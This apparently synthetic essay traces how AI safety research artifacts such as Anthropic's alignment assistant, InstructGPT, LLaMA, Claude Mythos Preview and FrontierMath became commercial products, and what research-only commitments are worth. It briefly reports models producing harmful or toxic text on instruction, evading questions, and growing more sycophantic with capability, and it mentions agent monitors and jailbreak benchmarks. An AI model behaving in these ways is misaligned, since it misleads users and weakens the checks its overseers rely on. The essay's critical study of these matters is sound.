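# How AI safety research artifacts become products, and what norms should govern the change

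## What a safety research artifact is and how it becomes a product

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary AI research by its goal, which is to show what a system will not do, even under attack, rather than what it can do. Alignment, the technical core of the field, is the problem of keeping a capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values.

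AI safety researchers produce artifacts as well as papers. They train models in order to study them, collect datasets of harmful and harmless answers, write standard tests, and build tools that attack or monitor AI systems. Some of these artifacts have commercial value. A model that answers helpfully and refuses dangerous requests is close to something customers will pay for, and a tool that finds failures in a laboratory's chatbot will also find them in a bank's. Since 2021, a number of artifacts have moved from research into commercial use, sometimes by their makers' choice and sometimes against the terms on which the makers had shared them. How much that matters depends largely on what the makers had told people beforehand.

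### Models, tests and licences

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Large models have billions of them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) notes that anyone who has the weights can usually rebuild the software needed to run them. Publishing the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", therefore lets everyone run, copy and alter it. If the maker instead keeps the weights on its own servers and only answers requests over the internet, the model is "closed", and the maker can watch how people use it and cut them off.

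A freshly trained language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly train it on human preferences. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, used this set-up. A separate preference model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

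Developers test the result in several ways. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which makes systems comparable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the standing weakness of benchmarks: if the questions get into a model's training data, the score rises without a matching rise in ability. Careful benchmark makers keep a held-out set of questions or answers that the developer never sees, so that somebody else can check the score.

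Licences fall into two broad families, permissive and non-commercial. A permissive licence lets people do nearly anything with the work, including sell it. The best-known example, the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, requires only that every copy keep the copyright and permission notices. A non-commercial licence forbids uses aimed mainly at making money. Creative Commons, which writes the most common of these licences, explains in its *NonCommercial interpretation* that the test depends on the use, not the user. A company can therefore use a non-commercial dataset for a non-commercial purpose, while a university that sells a product built on it may be in breach.

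Under the same guidance, the restriction binds everyone except the licensor, who can still sell the work on other terms, so a non-commercial label is no assurance that the maker will stay out of the market. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) describes such a case at the chip company NVIDIA. Its text-search model NV-Embed-v2 has a non-commercial licence because part of its training data came from Microsoft under research-only terms. In its documentation, NVIDIA directs paying customers to a separate commercial product line.

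### Three tests that can disagree

A safety research artifact is a model, dataset, benchmark, tool or method that its makers built mainly to study or reduce risks from AI. Three tests help show whether this was the main purpose: the purpose the makers stated at the time, the promises they attached, and whether other people relied on those promises.

Few artifacts have a clearer purpose than the assistant built by Askell and colleagues. They wrote that they wanted to align general-purpose AI with human preferences and values, and they built the assistant to study that problem. Other cases are less clear, partly because observers tend to infer an artifact's purpose from who made it. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure safety, calls this habit "safety by association": work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher gets the label by default. What the makers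 wrote when they started is better evidence of purpose.

A research artifact can have both an alignment purpose and a commercial use from the start, without anyone lying about either. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) introduced the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general ability that result from safety work, and one of its examples is training a model on what users prefer. Such training may make a model safer, but it also makes the model better at doing what customers want. Askell and colleagues defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and "helpful" is also a fair description of a product.

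The promise test is based on what the makers said about later use, which may not match their purpose. A team that publishes a red-teaming tool under the MIT licence has a safety purpose but has said publicly that anyone may sell the tool. NV-Embed-v2 is a research model with a commercial restriction but no particular connection to safety.

Reliance is what people did because of a promise, or something they took to be one. They may have worked for little or no pay, shared data, or scrutinised a system less closely because it was "only research". A later sale wrongs few people if nobody did anything like this, but if many did, even a vague assurance begins to matter.

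When the tests disagree, purpose should decide whether something counts as a safety research artifact. Promises and reliance matter more in deciding what its maker owes others when it becomes a commercial product.

### Six routes to a product

The transition is the point at which someone sells an artifact, releases it openly or builds it into a product. The most direct route is for the maker to sell it. The maker can also release it openly on permissive terms, which lets anyone use it commercially and cannot be undone, since copies will spread worldwide within days. Researchers can also build a business around their work, either by founding a company or by adding a product to their existing group. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes a group adding a product, under the heading "From Research to Product". The group studies how to monitor AI agents and is building Watcher, a tool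 that catches dangerous behaviour by agents that write code. A larger firm may also buy an artifact from its maker.

An artifact can also become a product without any decision by its maker, either because others reuse it against its terms or because it leaks. Such reuse can be unintentional. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application on the code-sharing site GitHub that incorporates a language model with a non-commercial licence. The application declares no licence, so a business that picks it up sees no sign of the model's restriction.

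The main cases between 2021 and 2026 are spread across these routes, and some took more than one. For BeaverTails and FrontierMath, the last column gives the route in dispute. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) lists BeaverTails's licence terms as non-commercial.

| Artifact | What it is | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2021 research assistant | Model for studying alignment | Maker sells a successor, the chatbot Claude |
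| LLaMA | Meta's language model, first shared with approved researchers | Leak, then open release of later versions by the maker |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General-purpose model with strong hacking ability | Maker sells it to approved users |
| BeaverTails | Dataset of questions and answers with safety labels | Reuse by others, under non-commercial terms |
| FrontierMath | Benchmark of advanced mathematics problems | Use by the AI developer that paid for it |
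| Promptfoo | Tool for testing and red-teaming AI applications | Larger firm buys the tool |
| Watcher | Monitor for coding agents | Research group builds a product |

### What holds a research-only commitment in place

A research-only commitment is any term or statement that limits an artifact to research. It comes in four forms, with very different consequences for anyone who ignores them.

A licence relies on copyright, which may be an adequate basis for datasets and code but is a doubtful one for model weights. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are probably not copyrightable, in which case there may be nothing to license. They also found that, as of 2024, no model maker had tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order, though some had suspended accounts. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still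 reports no settled precedent, although 17.8% of the models it examined carry custom licences with rules on acceptable use.

Licences also get lost as artifacts are reused. Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains of reuse, each running from a dataset through a model to an application, and measured how often the original obligations still appeared on the final product. Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of the chains where every link declared a licence. The rate was below 7% for every category with heavier obligations, including non-commercial terms. The study checked labels rather than conduct, so a missing label does not prove that anyone broke the terms, and the sample included only popular artifacts whose makers disclose their training data. But a restriction that no longer appears anywhere will stop very few people. Even the light duties of permissive licences mostly go unmet.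 An earlier audit by the same group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), found the required licence text and notices on only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need real compliance to add a contract or gated access. Courts can enforce a contract without relying on copyright in the same way, though some refuse to enforce a term that forbids copying that copyright law allows. The larger limit is that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, not a stranger who finds the file on a public website.

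Under gated access, the developer approves each user. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can revoke access from anyone who misbehaves without going to court. This is the strongest of the four against outsiders, as long as the weights stay on those servers. If the developer sends the weights to approved users instead, one recipient who leaks them, carelessly or deliberately, is enough to end its control over who has them. Gated access also doesn't restrain the developer, which can admit more users whenever it likes.

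That leaves public statements, in which the maker says in a blog post, paper or interview what it will or will not do. A maker that breaks its word mainly risks its reputation, though consumer law offers some protection. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission have warned companies that sell access to AI models that they must honour commitments to customers wherever they made them, including in marketing material. In earlier cases the agency forced businesses to delete models built on unlawfully obtained consumer data. But the warning concerns customers and their data. A researcher who wrote test questions for free, or a member of the public who was reassured by a promise of limited release, would find it much harder to establish grounds for a legal claim.

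Most of the strongest constraints, such as licences and gates, bind everybody but the maker. Binding the maker requires either a contract with somebody who is willing to sue or a public statement specific enough that breaking it would be embarrassing.

### Four outcomes

At any given date, such a commitment is in one of four conditions. It may still be kept. Its maker may have changed it, by selling what it had reserved for research or by rewriting the terms. Others may have bypassed it while the maker stood by it. Or outsiders may have no way to check it.

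A change by the maker is not necessarily misconduct. Circumstances change, and a company that announces new terms in advance treats people differently from one that edits a web page without notice. The FTC makes a similar distinction for customer data, saying that a quiet, retroactive amendment may be unfair or deceptive.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a condition or promise has been kept. Suppose a maker releases a dataset on condition that nobody trains a commercial model on it. According to Jewitt and colleagues, only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so outsiders have little evidence of whether the rest comply. Company promises are also hard to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the US government in 2023, using only what the companies disclosed. The average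 score was 53%. On the pledge to secure model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero, which may reflect poor security or good security that the companies didn't disclose. A condition or promise should therefore count as kept only when there is positive evidence that it was, and not merely because no scandal has emerged.

### Two hard examples

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would give only to organisations defending important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose skill at finding security flaws comes from its general strength in coding. It fails the purpose test because nobody built it mainly to reduce risk. Anthropic's promises about it look more like those made for a research artifact. The company restricted access to a group of launch partners and over 40 further organisations, said it did not plan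 to make this model generally available, and elsewhere called it a "gated research preview", a label for a system that users can try while its maker still describes it as under study. But it also said that, once free credits ran out, it would charge $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Presenting one system as both a safety effort and a commercial offer is dual-purpose framing. Mythos Preview is best treated as a product with a restriction attached for safety reasons. The restriction still deserves the same scrutiny as any research-only commitment, since software defenders and the public had reason to rely on it.

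FrontierMath is a harder case because it measures how well AI models do advanced mathematics, which is a capability and not a safety property. The research group Epoch AI created it. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions and could see the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50, and that many contributors had not known the details. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported on a post saying that most of them had believed their work would stay private with Epoch AI.

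FrontierMath is therefore not a safety research artifact if judged by its purpose, though it comes close if judged by what contributors relied on. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that it was not a safety project but argued that a number of safety-minded contributors would have declined if they had known of OpenAI's exclusive access. One mathematician who worked on it wrote there that they had guessed early on that an AI company was paying, drafted an email to withdraw, and in the end stayed. That contributor could at least weigh whether to take part, but those who thought the benchmark was a private test could not. Their complaint would be just as valid if the questions had been about safety.

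## Assistants built to study alignment that became commercial chatbots

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT both grew out of alignment research. Anthropic trained an assistant as a research subject, built better versions, and withheld the first Claude from the public for most of a year. OpenAI's alignment team ran its experiments on a service that already had customers. Researchers at both companies found that training meant to make a model safer also made people prefer using it.

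### The laboratory assistant

Askell and colleagues published their paper on the general assistant on 1 December 2021. They argued that alignment researchers once had a good excuse for not tackling the general problem directly, because nobody had a capable general-purpose AI to experiment on, but that this excuse no longer held now that large language models existed. The team trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), to see how each method's effect changed with size.

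The simplest method was a prompt. The researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and put them in front of whatever the user typed. Because a language model continues text, it carried on in the same character. They then trained a new model to behave roughly the same way without the prompt, a technique they called context distillation. They adjusted the new model's probabilities p(X) for ordinary text X to match the original model's probabilities p₀(X | C), where C is the prompt. The prompt made the models less toxic, especially the larger ones. The prompted models also often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the 14 conversations contained a refusal.

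Askell and colleagues then compared three ways of training a model to tell good behaviour from bad. In imitation learning, the model copies good examples. In binary discrimination, it learns to separate correct examples from incorrect ones. In ranked preference modelling, it learns to score the better of two answers higher. Ranking did much better than imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarising a text. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program passes its tests, binary discrimination did about as well as imitation. Most of what people want from an assistant is a matter of degree, so the result favoured training on human preferences.

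The team also checked for an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability caused by the safety measure. The prompt made small models worse at writing code, but the two largest wrote better code with it. Models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt on a test of predicting missing words.

In the paper's discussion of wider effects, Askell and colleagues expected assistants of this kind to be deployed outside research and wrote that whoever deployed them would have to take responsibility for their behaviour. They also warned that their comparisons might help others improve AI capabilities "without regard for safety", and that people might treat progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness.

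### The safer model was the better product

Four months later, the group trained an assistant with full reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected human preferences through two tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so that the model could learn what to avoid. In one version of the experiment, the team retrained the models on fresh feedback about once a week.

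After the training, small models did worse on a wide range of tests, but the two largest improved on every standard language test in the set except a trivia quiz. Models already specialised in programming improved at it after training on ordinary conversation. Crowdworkers preferred the best assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues cautioned against treating this as a measure of real-world performance.

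They also concluded that aligned models were likely to be "more user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones, so there was little reason to deploy a model without this training. Developers normally have to weigh a safety measure against any loss of performance, but for large models this training caused almost none.

Most of the commercial benefit came from training the assistants to be helpful. When people judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained only to be helpful over models also trained to be harmless, and the purely helpful models were far easier to talk into causing harm. A company that cared only about sales would have had good reason to train thoroughly for helpfulness and less thoroughly for harmlessness, at least until harmful answers began to drive customers away.

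Anthropic's earlier assistant had often dodged awkward questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. The company's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), addressed this by replacing human judgements about harm with around ten written principles. A model trained only to be helpful answers a provocative request, then criticises its answer against one principle and rewrites it, repeating the last two steps several times. The developer trains a model on the final versions. That model writes pairs of answers, and an AI picks the better one in each pair according to the principles. A preference model learns from those picks and from human judgements of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human feedback about harm.

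This method also appealed to businesses because it needed far fewer human labels and produced an assistant that explained its refusals. But the researchers had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way for research purposes". They recommended that a wider set of stakeholders redevelop them and that developers adapt them to where a model would be used. Anthropic did not mention any such revision in its launch announcement three months later.

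### OpenAI's shorter route

OpenAI's version had customers from the beginning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a project of the company's alignment team. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs, and the team used both to retrain GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. Most of the requests the contractors worked with came from customers who were trying earlier versions of InstructGPT and had received notices that the company might train on what they typed.

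Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

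"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, and that when instructed to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. It also acknowledges that the model was aligned with a particular group: the contractors, the researchers who instructed them, and customers whose interests could differ from those of their own users. The paper gives the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible.

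In late November 2022 OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling model to InstructGPT", free to use during what it called a research preview. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quoted the company describing the release as the latest step in its "iterative deployment". According to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022), more than a million people used it in less than a week. OpenAI's alignment researchers had been working on a commercial service all along, so the release did not break a research-only commitment. They saw the commercial work as a strength because real customers showed them which techniques worked.

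### How Claude reached the market

Anthropic had a comparable assistant months before ChatGPT appeared. According to its essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), the company had the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research "rather than public deployments". By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

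Companies including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo tested Claude privately for some months before its general launch on 14 March, six days after the essay. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*, written during the private testing, presented constitutional AI as the technique behind the new assistant. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) described a product based on research into "helpful, honest, and harmless AI systems" and reported that early customers found it less likely to produce harmful outputs and easier to steer. Anthropic was now advertising properties that had been research goals in 2021, alongside summarising, coding and drafting contracts.

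Anthropic therefore commercialised a method and a line of research, in a newer model than the ones from 2021. Claude's status in 2022 is less clear than the original assistant's, because Anthropic did not publicly describe its decision to hold the model back until about the time it reversed that decision.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic had promised rather little in writing. It came closest to a rule about commerce in its April 2022 paper, where Bai and colleagues wrote that developers should keep alignment datasets "separate from commercial data" and share them openly, because safety would suffer if alignment became a way to shut out competitors. Anthropic published its helpfulness data and said that the harmlessness data would follow. Outsiders cannot check whether it has kept its later alignment data separate from what it learns from customers.

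In the 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it must "make every effort" to avoid safety research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that it generally did not publish work on capabilities. The first statement is hard to test because almost any conduct is compatible with making every effort. Anthropic also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain levels of capability only if they met safety standards, which is easier to test. It published a policy of that kind in September 2023, and critics say it has since loosened the policy.

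The more serious dispute is about what people say they heard in private. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood Anthropic to have a policy of not advancing the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models. Critics report that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange that had also invested, had the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern has described a conversation with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October 2022. On Gwern's account, the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, so that it would neither lead a race nor drop out of it.

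Claude 1 and Claude 2 fitted that description. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, did not, since Anthropic presented it as an advance on the frontier. The critics think the company either broke a promise or let important backers believe in one it had never made, and they consider even the second serious for a company raising money to build a dangerous technology. When another critic raised the matter with some employees, they remembered a practical priority of the time and said it had never been an explicit commitment. The essay fits the employees' account better, because it attributes Claude's delay to the state of the competition and doesn't mention a standing rule.

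If there was a promise, whoever made it changed it without saying so. Without a written record, outsiders cannot establish that there was one. The investors could have asked for the policy in writing before investing, and had the bargaining power to get it. Critics say some people took jobs at Anthropic because of similar assurances. Any who did had less power to insist on a written policy and may have given up more.

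### How much of the safety gain was capability

Askell and colleagues' warning about capabilities came true in at least one sense, because preference training made language models much more useful. But Ouyang and colleagues noted that the original GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks if the user worded the request carefully. Their training also lowered scores on some public tests until they mixed in more of the kind of text GPT-3 was first trained on. Much of the improvement therefore came from making existing ability easier to reach. This is still a capability externality in practice, since customers pay for what they can get a model to do, and people who want to misuse it benefit too.

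*Safetywashing* measured the problem more broadly in 2024, using 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that varied most across the models, known as the first principal component. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it served as its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by their result on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of 100% means identical order and 0% means no relation. Higher safety scores always mean safer models, so a negative value means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

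| Safety benchmark | What a high score reflects | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that suits human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
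| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attack prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and by that standard around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. That half includes both measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what the training behind Claude and ChatGPT optimises. A company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model and then report the rise as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

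Preference training may still have made models safer. The study compared different models with one another, whereas Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models of the same design. They found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a difference that model size cannot explain. Capability is harder to rule out as an explanation for the results in Anthropic's first paper. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that they had made no effort to separate alignment from capability in the tests they wrote, and that the two were probably most entangled in their honesty questions.

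The figures also reflect only the time when they were measured. *Safetywashing* gives the example of older tests built from deliberately tricky inputs, which may once have measured something distinct but had come to track general ability. The paper recommends that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability, and that developers recheck old benchmarks as training methods change. It is less optimistic about informal rules, such as comparing methods only on the same model, because later researchers tend to drop them once a benchmark becomes popular. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who worked on *Safetywashing*, had also written the 2022 paper that introduced the term "capabilities externalities", so the concept and this test of it are not independent.

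### The case for a careful company at the frontier

The main defence of turning alignment research into products has four premises: safety research requires frontier models, building those models requires revenue, revenue requires products, and having a careful developer at the frontier is better than having none. Anthropic's 2023 essay argued for the first premise in detail but was much less explicit about money. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader asked why the company was deploying Claude at all, and said that if the reason was to fund safety research, Anthropic should say so.

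The claim that safety research needs frontier models has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, that methods such as constitutional AI do not work on small models, and that researchers need to see how safety changes with size. The 2022 results support this, because anyone who had tested preference training only on models below about 10 billion parameters would have wrongly concluded that alignment makes models less capable.

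But those results came from models of at most 52 billion parameters, when GPT-3 already had 175 billion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but it seems useful research could be done on large models that were not the largest. Much of it can also be done on models that somebody else has built. *Safetywashing* tested models that other organisations had released, such as Meta's Llama, and found that sycophancy gets worse with capability. The premise is strongest for dangers that do not yet exist in weaker systems, where it has the uncomfortable consequence that the company must build the dangerous system to study it.

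Whether frontier models need revenue depends on the year. Anthropic observed in 2023 that training them still cost far less than big science projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, which suggests that governments or donors could have paid. But it also wrote that the computation behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and few governments or donors could keep up with that for long. Private investors could, but they expect their money to lead to revenue. Google put about $300 million into Anthropic around the time that Claude was in private testing. Amodei has since acknowledged, when writing about possible funding from Gulf states, that the hope of further investment gives backers some soft power over a company.

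A company can earn revenue without selling the most capable model on the market. The policy Gwern described would have allowed Anthropic to sell second-best models indefinitely, and the company did roughly that for its first year as a vendor. Business customers can switch suppliers easily, so it might eventually have fallen behind. That is a reason to expect commercial pressure to push a careful company towards the frontier, which counts against the defence. Products also have some research value. The InstructGPT team learned from real use which techniques worked, though it also learned what its customers wanted, and satisfying customers is a narrower goal than safety.

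The claim that a careful developer is better than none is the hardest to test, since nobody can observe the same years without Anthropic. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected that it did not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face strong ones to accelerate. He also found no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The company did partly answer this second objection by arguing that if alignment research makes models more valuable, rivals have a selfish reason to invest in it. This is plausible for the parts of safety that customers notice, but much less so for the harmlessness training that made assistants slightly less helpful, or for the properties in the table that get worse as models improve.

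Others dispute what "careful" means. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quoted a passage that called Anthropic's strategy a "calculated bet". The commenter replied that the real danger was powerful AI in the hands of a few, and pointed to the company's defence work. Even people who accept Anthropic's definition have trouble checking whether the company meets it, because a high score on many popular safety benchmarks may only show that a developer can build capable models.

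The best evidence that Anthropic behaved differently is that it held Claude back for a year. It had a working assistant well before ChatGPT came out and gave up the chance to release one first. It ended this restraint once the public had access to something nearly as good, and by 2024 it was advancing the frontier itself. Such assistants would probably have reached the market without Anthropic, since OpenAI had described InstructGPT a month before Anthropic's paper on preference training. That reduces both Anthropic's share of the blame for speeding up the race and its share of the credit for making the products safer.

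## Models shared only with approved users

When Anthropic held back the first Claude, it announced no rule about who could use it. Meta and Anthropic later said publicly who could have a powerful model and on what terms. Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to defenders of important software in April 2026. Meta lost control of LLaMA within about a week. Anthropic had never given anybody the weights of its newest models, so it could still switch them off for every customer in a single evening.

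### Giving out the weights or keeping them

A developer that approves users individually loses most of its control over the model if it sends them the weights instead of running the model for them on its own servers. But the weights are more useful to researchers, who can then inspect the model's internals, retrain it, and repeat an old experiment years later without asking permission.

Users of a hosted model see only its answers and usually pay for each token. Hosting also lets the developer offer one model with different filters to different customers, as Anthropic later did with Mythos.

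Even when a model is hosted, thieves may steal its weights, and customers may train an imitation on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distill Claude. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, although it has since made exceptions for some of them.

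### LLaMA's week behind the gate

Meta opened applications for LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Fenwick's *LLaMA Drama* (2023) recounts that Meta offered it to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations under a non-commercial licence. The largest of the four models had 65 billion parameters, well under half as many as GPT-3, yet LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. Meta argued that too few researchers had access to large models, and that this slowed work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. Safety was therefore one of several purposes for LLaMA, which was a general language model.

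About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package. *Runaway LLaMA*, a report from the time, describes how people put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face and Meta filed takedown requests. These could remove a copy from a website, but the 4chan link used BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, so Meta had no central host to ask. The requests also had an uncertain legal basis, given Henderson and Lemley's doubts about whether copyright covers weights.

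Others soon ran the largest version of LLaMA on a single data-centre chip and a smaller one on a laptop. A software engineer, Alfredo Ortega, turned the model into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega maintained that the chatbot used a legitimately downloaded copy. If so, the model could have been put to such uses even without the leak.

Researchers who kept to LLaMA's terms were at a disadvantage after the model leaked. A Stanford team trained Alpaca, a LLaMA variant that follows instructions, but withheld its weights while discussing their release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

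The outcome of this commitment is "bypassed by others", since Meta stood by its terms and tried to enforce them. Meta still bears some responsibility, because it chose a restriction that would fail as soon as one of many recipients broke it, and that was never likely to last. It could have hosted the model instead, though this would have made the model much less useful for research.

### From research licence to Llama 2

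On 18 July 2023, less than five months after the first release, Meta let businesses use the next version, Llama 2, for free. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reported two restrictions. Companies with 700 million or more monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence, which seemed to exclude Snapchat and TikTok, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a rival language model.

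Analysts quoted by Robison attributed these terms to competition. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester thought Meta wanted to become the default supplier, and that giving away a capable model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. He added that businesses no longer needed to "hunt down illicit models". The leak had already made the old restriction much less useful, but that doesn't show that the leak caused Meta's decision.

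Meta did not break its earlier commitment by releasing Llama 2 under new terms, since Llama 2 was a new model and the company announced the terms openly. Researchers who had relied on the old terms lost nothing, because the new ones allowed them more. Anyone who had thought the restricted release was a safety measure had more reason to object, because the 700-million-user clause protected Meta's business and did nothing about bias or misinformation.

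Meta continued to publish the weights of its Llama models, up to Llama 4 in April 2025, and kept the clause about very large companies. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A more cautious policy could apply only to future models, because Meta cannot recall weights it has already released.

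### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Anthropic's main evidence that the model was dangerous was its ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) cites a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

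Willison, an independent software developer, noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement about it, but thought the caution was justified here, partly because of what people outside Anthropic had said. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had said that AI-assisted reports of security flaws were mostly worthless until recently but were now often good.

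The first 50 or so organisations could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so its announced per-token price mattered little at first. Customers could access the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

In its April announcement, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It hoped to let all its users deploy "Mythos-class" models eventually, but it needed to make progress on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before doing so. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Anthropic did not specify a test the safeguards would have to pass, or anyone outside the company who would decide whether they had passed.

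On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the existing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the company would not release such models to the general public.

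### The same model with a filter

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had the Preview. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months before this release, the company had found no existing safeguards sufficient.

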